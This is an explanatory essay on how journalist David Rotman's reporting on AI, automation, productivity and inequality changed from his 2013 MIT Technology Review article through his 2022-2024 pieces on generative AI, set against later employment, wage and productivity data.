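# How David Rotman's views on AI and work changed, 2013 to 2026

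## The 2013 article on technology and jobs, and what happened next

David Rotman is a science and business journalist who has written for more than a decade about how new technology affects jobs, wages and economic growth. According to his MIT Technology Review biography, he joined the magazine in January 1998 as a senior editor covering nanotechnology, was its editor from 2005 to 2018 and is now editor at large.

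Rotman is a reporter, not an economist, and the articles rest on interviews with economists who often disagree with one another. Quoting an economist doesn't mean Rotman agrees. Rotman's own opinion shows in the sentences that aren't attributed to anyone else, and to some extent in which source is quoted last. Headlines are weaker evidence because editors write them to attract readers.

Labor productivity is the value of goods and services produced per hour of work. Economists watch it closely because, over the long run, a country can pay people more per hour only if they produce more per hour. However, it does not determine who gets the money or how many people have jobs. Total factor productivity is the part of productivity growth that more equipment and better skills do not explain, and economists often treat it as a measure of innovation. Technological unemployment, a phrase John Maynard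 Keynes made popular in the 1930s, is the loss of work that occurs when machines replace labor faster than new work appears.

### The chart and its critics

In June 2013, Rotman published *How Technology Is Destroying Jobs* in MIT Technology Review. The US recession had ended four years earlier, but unemployment was still about 7.5 percent. The article centers on Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT's Sloan School of Management, who believed that technology had been destroying jobs faster than it created them. They had laid out much of the argument in their 2011 book, *Race Against the Machine*.

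Their best evidence was a chart of US productivity and US employment. The two lines rose together for decades after the Second World War. After 2000, productivity kept rising while employment sagged, and by 2011 the gap was wide. Brynjolfsson had a second chart, which showed that median income (the income of the household in the exact middle) failed to rise while gross domestic product soared. Brynjolfsson and McAfee used the term "the great decoupling" for the whole pattern of productivity continuing to rise after 2000 while employment and median income did not.

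The argument linking the chart to technology seems to be that if the economy were simply weak, productivity should have suffered along with jobs. It had not, so firms were evidently still getting more out of each hour of work, and digital technology was the obvious way to do that. The same technology would also explain why they needed fewer people. Brynjolfsson told Rotman he was confident that technology was behind both lines on the chart.

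Comparing productivity with employment has a weakness unrelated to computers. Productivity is output per hour, whereas employment is a head count that depends heavily on how many people want to work, so the two need not grow at the same rate. They may have done so for fifty years in large part because of the baby boom and women taking paid jobs, and both of those trends had ended by 2000. The economics blog Conversable Economist made this point in response to Rotman, and added that 2000 is a bad year to start from because the dot-com bubble had inflated employment. Using official figures, the blog counted 132.6 million jobs in December 2000 and 135.6 million in May 2013. A rise of about 2 percent in more than twelve years is dismal, but the period includes two recessions, the second the worst since the 1930s.

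Rotman included several doubts in the article. Richard Freeman, a labor economist at Harvard, said "No one really knows" what had slowed job growth, because the effect of technology is so hard to separate from everything else happening in the economy. Trade and two financial crises were the other obvious explanations. Freeman also doubted that technology could change so many industries fast enough to show up in the job numbers.

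David Autor, an MIT economist who has long studied computers and work, agreed that something had changed in 2000 but saw little evidence tying it to computers. He also doubted that US productivity had risen robustly in the previous decade. If he was right, there was no decoupling to explain, and the economy was creating few jobs because it was sluggish.

Autor did blame computers for job polarization, the growth of high-paid and low-paid jobs while middle-paid jobs shrink. Software took over bookkeeping, clerical work and repetitive factory tasks. Demand grew both for people who solve problems and for janitors, home health aides and restaurant workers, whose work is nearly impossible to automate. But even a large change in the mix of jobs can leave the total number unchanged.

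Other economists disputed even that account, at least for the years after 2000. A columnist on Common Dreams (2013) cited a paper by Larry Mishel, John Schmitt and Heidi Shierholz in which almost all employment growth since 2000 came in low-wage occupations, while high-wage occupations lost relative ground, as middle-wage ones did. Later figures in Econofact (2022) are similar. Among adults both with and without a college education, the share in high-paying jobs has fallen since 2000, and the share in low-paying jobs has risen over the longer run. More adults have degrees than before, so high-paying jobs did not necessarily shrink overall. Middle-wage work did shrink, but workers who lost it after 2000 were probably more likely to move into lower-paid jobs than higher-paid ones.

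Lawrence Katz, also of Harvard, raised the historical objection. Farming employed 41 percent of Americans in 1900 and 2 percent in 2000, and the country did not run out of work. Katz knew of no such shift that had reduced the number of jobs for long. He expected the pattern to hold but called the matter "genuinely a question".

### Where Rotman came down

The headline states as fact a claim that Rotman reports as contested. Even the "Why it matters" line at the top of his article is conditional: economic theory and government policy will need rethinking if technology is indeed destroying jobs.

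In sentences not attributed to anyone else, Rotman is calmer still. Judging by history, Rotman wrote, if digital technology was holding down job creation, the shock was "most likely" temporary, although painful. Rotman looked for evidence that machines had displaced workers on a large scale, but found it hard to come by. One reason is the difference between automation, in which a machine does a worker's task, and augmentation, in which it makes the worker more capable. Rotman visited Kiva Systems, whose robots carried racks of goods to human packers, and wrote about Baxter, a friendly-looking factory robot from Rethink Robotics. Both companies had designed their machines to work beside people, and Rotman did not expect robots like these to replace most factory workers any time soon.

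Rotman worried more about clerical and some professional work, because artificial intelligence combined with large amounts of data was starting to give machines a more humanlike ability to reason. He could easily imagine IBM's Watson, which had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, replacing many of the people still answering phones in call centers.

Rotman agreed much more with Brynjolfsson and McAfee about inequality. Whatever technology's effect on the number of jobs, he found it "hard to ignore" their warning that it was widening the gap between the tech-savvy and everyone else, and the article ends with some people winning the race against the machine and many others losing it. So he thought the jobs would probably return but was much less sure that incomes would recover. Rotman was the magazine's editor at the time, which makes the article's alarming headline harder to attribute to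 someone else.

### Atkinson's rebuttal

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favors faster technological change, criticized the headline. ITIF told its readers that the title summed up Rotman's thesis and pointed them to a rebuttal by its president, Robert Atkinson. In *Robots Are Not the Enemy*, Atkinson (2013) denied any logical relationship between job growth and productivity. Miller and Atkinson (2013) made the full case the same month in *Are Robots Taking Our Jobs, or Making Them*, where they quoted Rotman's description of the chart and tried to refute it.

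Their main charge is the "lump of labor" fallacy, the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work. Suppose software lets an insurance company handle its policies with fewer clerks. Competition forces premiums down, policyholders spend what they save on restaurants and books, and those businesses hire. If the savings instead go to the remaining staff as wages or to shareholders as profits, they spend the money too.

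Miller and Atkinson then turn to the historical record. In the 1970s and early 1980s, productivity grew slowly while employment grew fast, contrary to what the chart would suggest. Job growth slowed in the 2000s largely because the long movement of women into paid work had peaked. They also argue that productivity growth should have sped up if robots were taking the jobs, but it had been falling since 2000 while unemployment rose.

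That last argument is a good one, and a stronger version of Autor's doubt. Their figures on job turnover also make it harder to argue that jobs were being destroyed. In 2011 US employers created 15.7 million jobs and eliminated 13.1 million, the fewest eliminated since 1995. The problem was weak hiring. But the figures can't fully rule out technology as a cause, because a firm that buys software instead of hiring a new clerk eliminates no job in these statistics.

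Some of the other evidence is weaker than it seems. Miller and Atkinson cite a McKinsey study in which only 1 percent of 71 ten-year periods since 1929 combined rising productivity with falling employment. But the US population was growing, so employment would have risen in nearly every decade anyway, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee's complaint was that it had stopped keeping up. Miller and Atkinson also promise to explain how higher productivity leads to more jobs, then insist a few pages later that productivity and total employment growth have never had any causal link. These claims are in some tension, though they may be compatible if demography fixes the size of the workforce and productivity affects only how many of its members find work.

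The rebuttal mostly answers Rotman's headline, since his article had already included Katz's history and Autor's doubts about productivity. Rotman had also interviewed Kiva's founder, Mick Mountz, who explained that cheaper order handling let online retailers survive, expand and hire, the same effect as in the insurance example. Rotman worried most about who gains, which the lump-of-labor argument doesn't address. Whether the savings go to customers, workers or shareholders may make little difference to the number of jobs, but it has a large effect on inequality.

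The two camps disagreed less than their titles implied. When McAfee debated Atkinson that September, he held technology only "partially responsible" for the decline in jobs, according to MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *ITIF Debate* (2013). Miller and Atkinson conceded that if machines became better than people at unstructured problems and non-routine manual work, it would be hard to see why anyone would need human labor, but they treated that prospect as science fiction. ITIF was still making the lump-of-labor argument, now about AI, in *Will Artificial Intelligence Turn Out to Be a Dream Killer* (2026).

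### The two sequels

In his next long article on the subject, *Technology and Inequality* (2014), Rotman mostly set aside the number of jobs. He began with the homeless people of Palo Alto and asked why the rich had pulled so far ahead of everyone else. The French economist Thomas Piketty partly blamed the pay of top executives, which he considered unjustified, and warned that when the return on capital exceeds the economy's growth rate, inherited fortunes grow faster than wages. Brynjolfsson blamed technology, especially a superstar effect in which the best product takes the whole market and its founders get the money, because software costs almost nothing to copy. Autor thought that differences in education among the other 99 percent mattered much more. The gap in median earnings between men with a college degree and men with only a high school diploma grew from $17,411 in 1979 to $34,969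 in 2012.

By then, Brynjolfsson acknowledged that measured productivity had grown slowly since around 2005, which weakens much of the evidence in the previous year's chart. He attributed the slow growth to the recession and to companies that had not yet learned to use digital tools. In *Technology and Inequality*, Rotman concluded that whether technology causes inequality is the wrong question. He argued that technology had raised the demand for skill, that American schools had not given poor children those skills, and that it was the institutions that needed to change.

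Rotman returned to jobs in *Who Will Own the Robots?* (2015), when machine learning was improving quickly. Hod Lipson, a roboticist at Cornell, told him that technology was still creating new and better jobs, but fewer of them than it destroyed. An opinion writer at HuffPost quoted Lipson without the part about new and better jobs, which makes him sound much more alarmed. Rotman stayed cautious about the past and called technology a plausible but partial explanation for the decline of the middle class. He went further about the future in his last paragraph than in anything he had written in 2013, saying that robots and AI will "inevitably replace many jobs", that the owners of capital will benefit, and that the outcome depends on how widely people share that ownership. Freeman, a doubter in 2013, also took up ownership. In Harvard Magazine's *Who Owns the Robots Rules the World*, he observed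 that nothing in economics guarantees displaced workers new jobs that pay as well as their old ones.

### What happened to jobs and wages

US payroll employment recovered, rising from 135.6 million in May 2013 to about 152 million by December 2019, a gain of some 12 percent. Unemployment fell to about 3.5 percent, the lowest in half a century. The unemployment rate leaves out people who have given up looking for work, so a better check is the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job. That share rose from about 76 percent to just over 80, a little short of its peak in 2000. Median household income after inflation grew by more than 15 percent between 2013 and 2019, to a record of about $68,700 by the Census Bureau's count, although changes in the survey account for some of the increase. Labor productivity grew by only about 1 percent a year over the same period, so employment had become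 the faster-growing of the two lines on Brynjolfsson's chart.

The great decoupling failed as a forecast. McAfee had not expected the vanished jobs to return, but the total number of jobs did recover once the economy had. Many others shared his pessimism. In a 2016 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Atkinson cited a survey of 1,896 experts, nearly half of whom thought technology would destroy more jobs than it created by 2025. In 2025, US payrolls exceeded 155 million jobs.

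Machines may still have displaced some workers before 2013. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared local labor markets from 1990 to 2007 and found that robots had large negative effects on employment and wages, as Wolf Street's *How Many Jobs Do Robots Destroy* reported. In *The zombie robot argument lurches on*, the Economic Policy Institute rejected the press's interpretation of this work and saw no evidence that automation leads to joblessness or inequality overall. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Acemoglu and Restrepo themselves estimated a national loss of at most about 670,000 jobs, which is a disaster for certain factory towns but hardly visible in a workforce of well over 100 million.

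The warning about inequality is harder to judge. McAfee had told Rotman that the middle seemed to be going away. Part of it moved up to higher incomes. The Aspen Economic Strategy Group, in *Is the Decline of the Middle Class Greatly Exaggerated*, calculated that 48.5 percent of households had incomes under $50,000 in 1980 and 40.7 percent in 2017, both in 2019 dollars. But Econofact reports that the real earnings of less-educated workers, especially men without college, have fallen over four decades. Both findings can be true because more households have two earners and more people have degrees.

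After 2020, wage inequality fell, which few people had predicted. Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew found in *The Unexpected Compression* (2023) that pay at the bottom had risen much faster than pay at the top. They estimated that this undid roughly a third of the growth since 1980 in the gap between high earners (the 90th percentile) and low earners (the 10th). Young workers without degrees gained the most, often by moving to better-paying employers during a labor shortage. Employers were still using computers throughout, so low pay evidently also depends a good deal on how hard they have to compete for workers, a cause that hardly figures in the 2013 article. However, most of the rise in the gap remained, and Rotman's point that an economy can add jobs and still leave many people behind still holds.

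### The examples

The machines and forecasts in the 2013 article had mixed fortunes. Brynjolfsson and McAfee saw the robot Baxter as a sign that technology was "on the cusp of exploding", according to Prospect, but its maker was out of business five years later. The MIT roboticist John Leonard, by contrast, underestimated the technology. His claim that a semiautonomous taxi would still have a driver is true almost by definition, but he was explaining why robots would not simply replace people on a massive scale in his lifetime. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers, though the scale is still small. Waymo, the market leader, had around 2,500 cars in late 2025.

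Kiva is the hardest case to judge. Amazon, which bought the company in 2012, has added workers as it added robots, which fits what Mountz told Rotman. But it is not clear from this how many people Amazon would have hired without the robots, or how many shop workers elsewhere lost their jobs to online retail. In October 2025 the New York Times reported on internal Amazon plans to use automation to avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027.

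| Example | In the 2013 article | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Baxter robot | A cheap, safe helper for small factories; its creator, Rodney Brooks, compared it to an electric drill | Sales disappointed, and Rethink Robotics closed in October 2018 |
| IBM's Watson | In testing as an aid to doctors; Rotman expected it to replace many call-center workers | IBM agreed in 2022 to sell its Watson health data business. The US had about 2.4 million customer service representatives in 2013 and about 2.8 million ten years later |
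| Kiva warehouse robots | Up to four times as many orders per warehouse; Mountz doubted that they cost many jobs | Amazon had a million robots by mid-2025. Its workforce grew from under 100,000 at the end of 2012 to about 1.5 million |
| Leonard's taxi forecast | The semiautonomous taxi "will still have a driver" | Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By 2025 it was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week in several cities |

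## The slow-growth articles of 2016 to 2020

Miller and Atkinson had objected in 2013 that if machines were taking jobs, productivity should also have grown faster. Yet in April 2016 Rotman wrote that productivity growth had been "dismal for more than a decade", a period that covers most of the years in which Brynjolfsson and McAfee saw their great decoupling. Machines could displace many workers in a few industries while the others stagnate, but it is much harder to reconcile widespread job losses to machines with slow productivity growth across the whole economy. In his two main articles of 2016, Rotman did not return to the 2013 argument and worried instead that new technology was doing too little.

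### Gordon's thesis

Rotman's *Tech Slowdown Threatens the American Dream* (2016) is mostly about *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, a book by the Northwestern University economist Robert Gordon. Gordon argues that the century from 1870 to 1970 cannot be repeated, because electric light, the internal combustion engine, running water and antibiotics changed nearly everything about daily life, and a country can make most of those changes only once. In his view, inventions since 1970 have mainly changed entertainment, communication and information. Gordon (2016), in *American Growth Has Slowed Down. Get Used to It*, gives the example that the kitchen of 1900 had no electric appliances, while the appliances of 1950 closely resemble today's, apart from the microwave oven.

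His main evidence is total factor productivity, which by his figures grew 1.89 percent a year from 1920 to 1970 but only 0.57 percent from 1970 to 1994. Growth recovered to 1.03 percent from 1994 to 2004, when companies were putting computers and the internet to use, then fell to 0.4 percent from 2004 to 2014. At the 1920 to 1970 rate, innovation alone would double output per hour in about 37 years, compared with more than 170 years at the 2004 to 2014 rate.

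Gordon expected the slow pace to continue. After accounting for what he calls headwinds, such as rising inequality and weak education, he forecast that median disposable income would grow by 0.3 percent a year through 2040, or about 8 percent in twenty-five years.

Rotman accepted the diagnosis. John Fernald of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco told him that the slowdown was real and had begun around 2004, too early for the financial crisis to have started it. Rotman wondered whether decades of slow growth explained the anger of the 2016 election, though he called this speculation risky and pointed out that people were also angry in the 1960s, when the economy was booming. He also repeated a more doubtful claim, that real incomes shrank between 1972 and 2013 for all but the very top earners. This is hard to reconcile with the fall in the share of households with low incomes since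 1980. The claim is probably based on tax returns, which leave out most government benefits and employers' health insurance.

Rotman disagreed with Gordon about the future. He wrote that Gordon's skepticism about AI, driverless cars and 3-D printing "often sounds unjustified, even arbitrary". Daron Acemoglu of MIT also found it hard to believe that innovation had slowed. He thought the technologies then five to ten years from use were "amazingly rich", and that the open question was whether they would raise productivity. (He later estimated that generative AI would raise it only slightly.) Tyler Cowen of George Mason University, who had written a book about stagnation, thought big advances might be 15 to 20 years away and asked how anyone could know they wouldn't come.

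"Arbitrary" is a little unfair, because Gordon did give reasons, at least in his own article later that year. He wrote that much of AI went into marketing, where one company's gain is another's loss, and that elsewhere it had made only small inroads, in legal searches, voice recognition and translation. But these are facts about AI in 2016, and Rotman was right that Gordon's forecast to 2040 doesn't follow from them. Rotman still allowed, in his last paragraph, that Gordon could be right about the great inventions, and argued that the outcome would depend partly on investment and policy.

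### Looking for the missing growth

Two months later, in *Dear Silicon Valley* (2016), Rotman tried to estimate what the slowdown had cost. Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, had compared US labor productivity growth of 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2015 with 2.8 percent in the decade before. Syverson calculated that if the earlier rate had continued, the economy would have produced $2.7 trillion more in 2015, about $8,400 for every American.

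Rotman wrote that no one really knew the cause of the slow growth, but he favored the explanation that companies were struggling to turn digital technology into real changes in the largest parts of the economy, such as health care, manufacturing and transportation. Even Brynjolfsson called the process "disappointingly difficult".

Michael Mandel of the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, supported this view with numbers. He divided the economy into digital industries, such as finance and business services, and physical ones, such as manufacturing and health care. The physical industries accounted for 80 percent of the economy but only 35 percent of investment in information technology. Their productivity grew by 0.9 percent a year, compared with 2.8 percent in the digital industries. The average of the two rates, weighted by share of the economy, is about 1.3 percent, which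 matches Syverson's national figure.

Mandel saw this as a reason for optimism, because the physical industries still had much to gain. He may have been too hopeful. Those industries may buy few computers because computers don't help them much. Software doesn't help a nurse wash more patients in an hour, for example.

David Autor also pointed out that cheaper computing doesn't store energy, and that a Tesla's battery was still expensive and heavy, despite the car's clever software. He thought the economy needed to clear such "bottlenecks" in energy, education and health care. Rotman agreed, and noticed that his magazine's annual list of notable companies had far fewer energy and materials firms than in 2010. Aquion Energy, one of the two battery startups he picked out from the 2016 list, filed for bankruptcy the following year. The battery bottleneck still eased, as prices fell by well over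 half in the next eight years, mostly because manufacturers, many of them Chinese, made familiar lithium-ion cells more cheaply and in enormous numbers. AI had little to do with the price drop, which supports Autor, but the drop also didn't require the kind of radical new technology that Rotman was calling for.

By *The productivity paradox* (2018), Rotman had come to favor one explanation for why productivity growth measured weak despite impressive new technology. Gordon denies that the technology is so impressive. Others blame the statistics, which put almost no value on free services such as Google's and Facebook's. Rotman thought both views were probably wrong. He wrote, without attributing the view to any economist, that companies were likely using many new technologies "to simply replace workers and not to create new tasks", and that hardly anyone was yet using the technologies that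 could matter most. Driverless vehicles were missing from most roads, robots were rare outside factories, and AI was a mystery to most companies.

The point about replacing workers brings back the conflict between the two fears. A machine that replaces a worker ought to raise output per hour, and Rotman didn't explain why it wouldn't. One possible reason is that the machine is barely cheaper than the worker, so the company saves very little, and the worker may end up in a job where an hour of work produces less than before. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call such machines "so-so technologies". They can displace workers while growth stays slow, but they are much less impressive than the machines that alarmed people in 2013.

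### The delay argument

Brynjolfsson told Rotman in 2018 that the economy might be going through a "replay of the late '80s". In 1987 the economist Robert Solow had joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, but within a decade productivity was climbing fast. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019) make the full argument in their chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*. They consider four explanations: that the hopes are false, that the statistics are wrong, that a few companies capture the gains and waste much of them fighting over them, and that new technology takes a long time to pay off. They favor the last, mainly because it means the optimists can be right about the technology even if the pessimists are right that productivity is growing slowly.

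They begin by showing that slow growth is a poor guide to future growth. In US data since 1948, productivity growth in one ten-year period explains less than 1 percent of the variation in the next period's growth for labor productivity, and about 2 percent for total factor productivity. This weakens forecasts that simply extend the recent trend, as Gordon's partly does. But the data cover only about seven separate decades, too few to reliably detect a real pattern.

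AI may be a general-purpose technology, one that companies throughout the economy use but that pays off only after they reorganize around it. Electricity is the standard example. About thirty years after the shift to modern alternating current began, at least half of American factories still had no electric power. Early adopters often just replaced the factory's central power source with an electric one, which saved a little money. The large gains came when managers gave each machine its own motor, which let them put machines wherever the work required and build proper assembly lines. Something similar happened with computers. Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt had found that the benefits of a firm's spending on information technology peaked after about seven years, and firms installing large planning systems usually spent several times as much on training and redesigning their work as on the hardware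 and software.

Even so, a boom is not certain. John Van Reenen, then at MIT, told Rotman that Europe had largely missed the computer boom of the 1990s because its companies were less able to adapt.

### How the J curve works

Reorganizing also distorts the statistics. When a company cleans up its data, retrains its staff and redesigns its procedures, it is investing in something valuable, but the national accounts mostly don't record this as investment. Economists call the result intangible capital. Brynjolfsson and colleagues show that the error this causes in total factor productivity growth is the difference between two quantities:

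measured growth − true growth = (unrecorded capital's share of output × its growth rate) − (unrecorded investment's share of output × its growth rate)

Early on, unrecorded investment grows fast while the stock of capital is still small, so measured growth is too low. Later the investment levels off and then shrinks, while the capital it built goes on producing. Measured growth is then too high, because statisticians can't see the capital and attribute its output to innovation. Once the investment and the capital both stop growing, the error disappears. The predicted dip and later rise in measured productivity is called the J curve, after the shape of the letter.

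A small example with invented numbers shows the same thing for labor productivity. Suppose an insurance office works 1,000 hours a week and produces $50 of services per hour. It adopts AI, and for a time its staff spend 100 of those hours reorganizing the work. The last column shows the value of what they build in those hours, counted at $50 an hour because the office gave up that much output to build it.

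| Stage | Hours serving customers | Hours reorganizing | Measured output | Measured output per hour | Output per hour, counting what staff built |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 0 | $50,000 | $50 | $50 |
| Reorganizing | 900 | 100 | $45,000 | $45 | $50 |
| Afterwards | 1,000 | 0 | $57,000 | $57 | $57 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 percent even though the staff are working as well as ever. It then jumps by 27 percent, although the real improvement is only 14 percent. An economist who looked only at the middle row would conclude that AI had made the office less productive.

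The mechanism is plausible, but in the 2010s it was probably too weak to explain much of the slowdown. Companies invested about $80 billion in self-driving cars between 2014 and 2017 and had almost nothing to sell for it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that this could have lowered measured labor productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points a year, but growth had fallen by 1.5 points. The timing is also wrong, since the slowdown began around 2004 and modern machine learning only took off in about 2012. The delay argument can explain why AI had not yet helped, but the best explanation for the fall in growth is probably that the boom from computers and the internet had ended, as Gordon says. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say only that low growth "may partially reflect" the costs of adjustment, in a summary quoted in MIT IDE's *New Research Addresses AI-Productivity Paradox* (2018).

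The argument is also hard to disprove, because a false hope and a real general-purpose technology look the same in the statistics for years, perhaps decades.

### AI as a method of invention

Rotman found a more hopeful idea in an interview with Scott Stern of MIT. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, Cockburn, Henderson and Stern had proposed that AI might matter most as a new method of invention. While a driverless truck makes transport cheaper, a better way of finding drugs, materials and designs could speed up many other inventions, and so raise the rate of growth for as long as it keeps working. Stern suggested that any innovation explosion could take decades to appear, telling Rotman, "check back with me in 2050".

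Rotman devoted *AI is reinventing the way we invent* (2019) to this possibility. Van Reenen, Nicholas Bloom, Chad Jones and Michael Webb had found that research itself was becoming less productive, with the progress the United States gets from each researcher falling by about 5.3 percent a year. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

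This gave Rotman a better reply to Gordon than he'd had in 2016. He wrote that few economists believed the big inventions were used up. It made more sense that the remaining ones had become harder to find, partly because each generation of scientists has more to learn before it can add anything. If so, an easier way of searching would help. Chemists estimate that there are 10 to the power of 60 possible drug-like molecules. People can test only a tiny fraction of them, but software trained on known molecules can predict which of the others are worth testing.

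Rotman's examples were still mostly plans. Alán Aspuru-Guzik, a chemist at the University of Toronto, was waiting for a $1.2 million robot to arrive by ship. With it, he expected to make about 48 new materials every two days, with AI choosing each experiment. Developing a material took 15 to 20 years, and Tonio Buonassisi of MIT wanted to cut that to between two and five. Angel Guzman-Perez, a drug researcher at Amgen, cautioned that his field had already been through several supposed revolutions in automated chemistry, none of which could "magically get you a new drug".

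According to the subtitle, AI's biggest impact will be helping people make discoveries. In the article, Rotman says only that it might be. He adds that chemistry was still waiting for its "AlphaGo moment", a reference to the program that had beaten the world's best players at the board game Go. He was still more hopeful here than in any of the earlier articles.

A year later, Rotman was worried about hardware. In February 2020 he published *We're not prepared for the end of Moore's Law*, about the long-standing pattern in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. Cheap, ever-faster chips had driven much of the 1994–2004 boom. Rotman used an argument by Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth, who explain in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2023) that better chips attracted more buyers, whose money paid for further improvements. As that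 cycle breaks down, they argue, computing splits into a fast lane, for uses that get powerful specialized processors, and a slow lane for the rest. AI went into the fast lane, and specialized chips made most of its later progress possible, so the end of Moore's Law has held it back much less than one might have feared.

### The record

Up to 2022 the statistics favored Gordon. US labor productivity growth improved somewhat in 2018 and 2019 and then jumped in 2020, but largely because the pandemic closed restaurants, hotels and other businesses with low output per hour, which raised the average for everyone still working. In 2022 it fell by 1.7 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics in March 2023, matching the worst year on record, 1974. Over the three years together, growth averaged between 1.5 and 2 percent a year, well short of the 2.8 percent of the boom. (The Bureau of Labor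 Statistics has since reported a better year, with growth of 2.1 percent in the twelve months to the third quarter of 2026.)

Brynjolfsson and colleagues had described two ways AI might raise productivity growth. If self-driving vehicles replaced 2 million of 3.5 million drivers over ten years, annual productivity growth would rise by about 0.17 percentage points. If AI took over the work of 60 percent of call-center staff over the same length of time, it would rise by about 0.1 points. Neither had happened on any scale by 2022. They had presented both as possibilities and given no start date, so this is more a disappointment than a failed forecast.

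Gordon's income forecast did worse. Median household income rose about twice as much between 2013 and 2019 as he expected disposable income to rise in twenty-five years. The two measures differ, and some of the rise came before his forecast or was recovery from the recession. Still, only a very long stagnation could now bring average growth down to his 0.3 percent a year.

The idea of AI as a method of invention has held up best, though so far more in mathematics than in Rotman's chosen fields. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and that independent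 mathematicians announced the next day that it had passed several such checks. AI had also helped solve the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, that autumn. In biology, AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, earned two of its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Materials are further behind. Smit and Garcia (2026), in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, blame scarce data and the difficulty of making what the software proposes, a bottleneck Aspuru-Guzik had described to Rotman seven years earlier. Unlike a proof, which a computer can check by itself, a new battery material has to be made, tested for years and produced in a new factory before it can add anything to output per hour.

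## Automation or help for workers: the articles of 2022 to 2024

In 2018 Rotman suspected that companies were using new technology mostly to replace workers. By April 2022, when he published *How to solve AI's inequality problem*, an economist had made the full argument. Productivity was still growing slowly, and incomes were still much more unequal than in 1980. Rotman thought one reason for both might be that too much AI imitated people instead of helping them do new things.

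### The Turing Trap

The economist was Erik Brynjolfsson, by then at Stanford, who made the argument in his essay *The Turing Trap* (2022). In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence by whether a person exchanging written messages with it could tell it from a human. Brynjolfsson thinks AI researchers have focused too much on imitation. He told Rotman that matching a human is a "lazy, low bar".

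One of his reasons is that there is more to gain from making new things than from automating existing tasks. If the ancient Greeks had built machines that could do every job of their time, they would have had plenty of leisure and clay pots, but no vaccines or airplanes. Automating existing tasks makes existing things cheaper, which is worth having, but most of the rise in living standards since then came from things nobody could make before.

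His other reason is about power. Workers can't bargain for much if a machine can do their jobs equally well, but they are in a better position if they use the machine to do something new, because it is little use without them. If AI mostly replaces people, income shifts to those who own it, and political influence tends to follow. The people who lose out then have less and less power to change the direction of the technology, which is why Brynjolfsson calls it a trap.

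Companies have financial reasons to choose automation. A manager can calculate beforehand what replacing a worker will save, while a new service requires redesigning the business for an uncertain return. The US tax code adds to the incentive. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labor at an effective rate of more than 25 percent, and equipment and software at about 5 percent. A machine can therefore cost a company less than a worker even when it does the job no better. Brynjolfsson wants the tax code to stop favoring capital over labor.

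This seems a sounder remedy than asking researchers to choose better projects, because they often can't know in advance whether a tool will replace workers. An employer whose copywriters become twice as fast can sell twice as much copy or dismiss half of them. The choice probably depends more on how much copy customers want than on the software's design.

Rotman also cited Acemoglu's estimate that automation caused 50 to 70 percent of the growth in US wage inequality between 1980 and 2016. In 2014, David Autor had put much more weight on education. The two explanations overlap, because most of the people who lost routine work had no degree. Rotman, who had mostly blamed schools and other institutions in 2014, now put much of the responsibility on the people who design and buy the technology.

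### ChatGPT and the first experiments

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Four months later Rotman, in *ChatGPT is about to revolutionize the economy*, described a "gold rush" into generative AI, which produces text, images or code. He thought companies clearly had a chance to make money, but the effect on workers and the economy was much less clear. He hoped the new tools would make many workers more capable and end nearly two decades of slow growth. He feared that companies would use them to eliminate well-paid creative and analytical jobs, and that a few technology firms would get richer while the economy hardly grew. This fear combines his worries of 2013 and 2016. The headline presents a revolution as certain, but its second half, "We need to decide what that looks like", is closer to what he wrote.

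Rotman took his figures for the number of jobs affected from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning and Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI and Daniel Rock of the University of Pennsylvania. They divided about 1,000 occupations into tasks and had both people and GPT-4 judge whether each task was exposed, meaning that a language model, alone or with extra software, could at least halve the time it took without loss of quality. About 80 percent of US workers were in occupations where at least a tenth of the tasks were exposed, and 19 percent were in occupations where at least half were. Well-paid work was the most exposed, which had not been true of earlier automation.

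Exposure doesn't necessarily mean job loss. In Social Europe's *The promise and peril of generative AI*, the economist Diane Coyle reported the 80 percent as workers who could see some of their tasks "automated". But someone still has to spend time on a task that takes half as long, and Eloundou and her coauthors didn't predict whether AI would help workers or replace them. Much of the exposure also depended on software that nobody had built yet. With a language model alone, people could do only about 15 percent of tasks in half the time.

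Rotman's hope rested on an experiment by two MIT graduate students, Noy and Zhang, described in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 453 college-educated professionals, such as marketers, consultants and human resources staff. (Rotman saw an earlier draft, with slightly fewer participants.) Each person wrote two short pieces that their job might require, such as a press release or a delicate email. Half, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT for the second piece. People from the same professions graded the work without knowing who had used it. ChatGPT cut the average time by 40 percent and raised quality by 18 percent. The people who had done worst on the first piece improved most, so the gap between good and bad writers narrowed.

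Autor saw a large opportunity in this. He told Rotman that many experienced people were "lying fallow" after losing factory and office jobs. If AI could supply some of the specialized knowledge they lacked, they might move into health care or teaching, where there was plenty of work.

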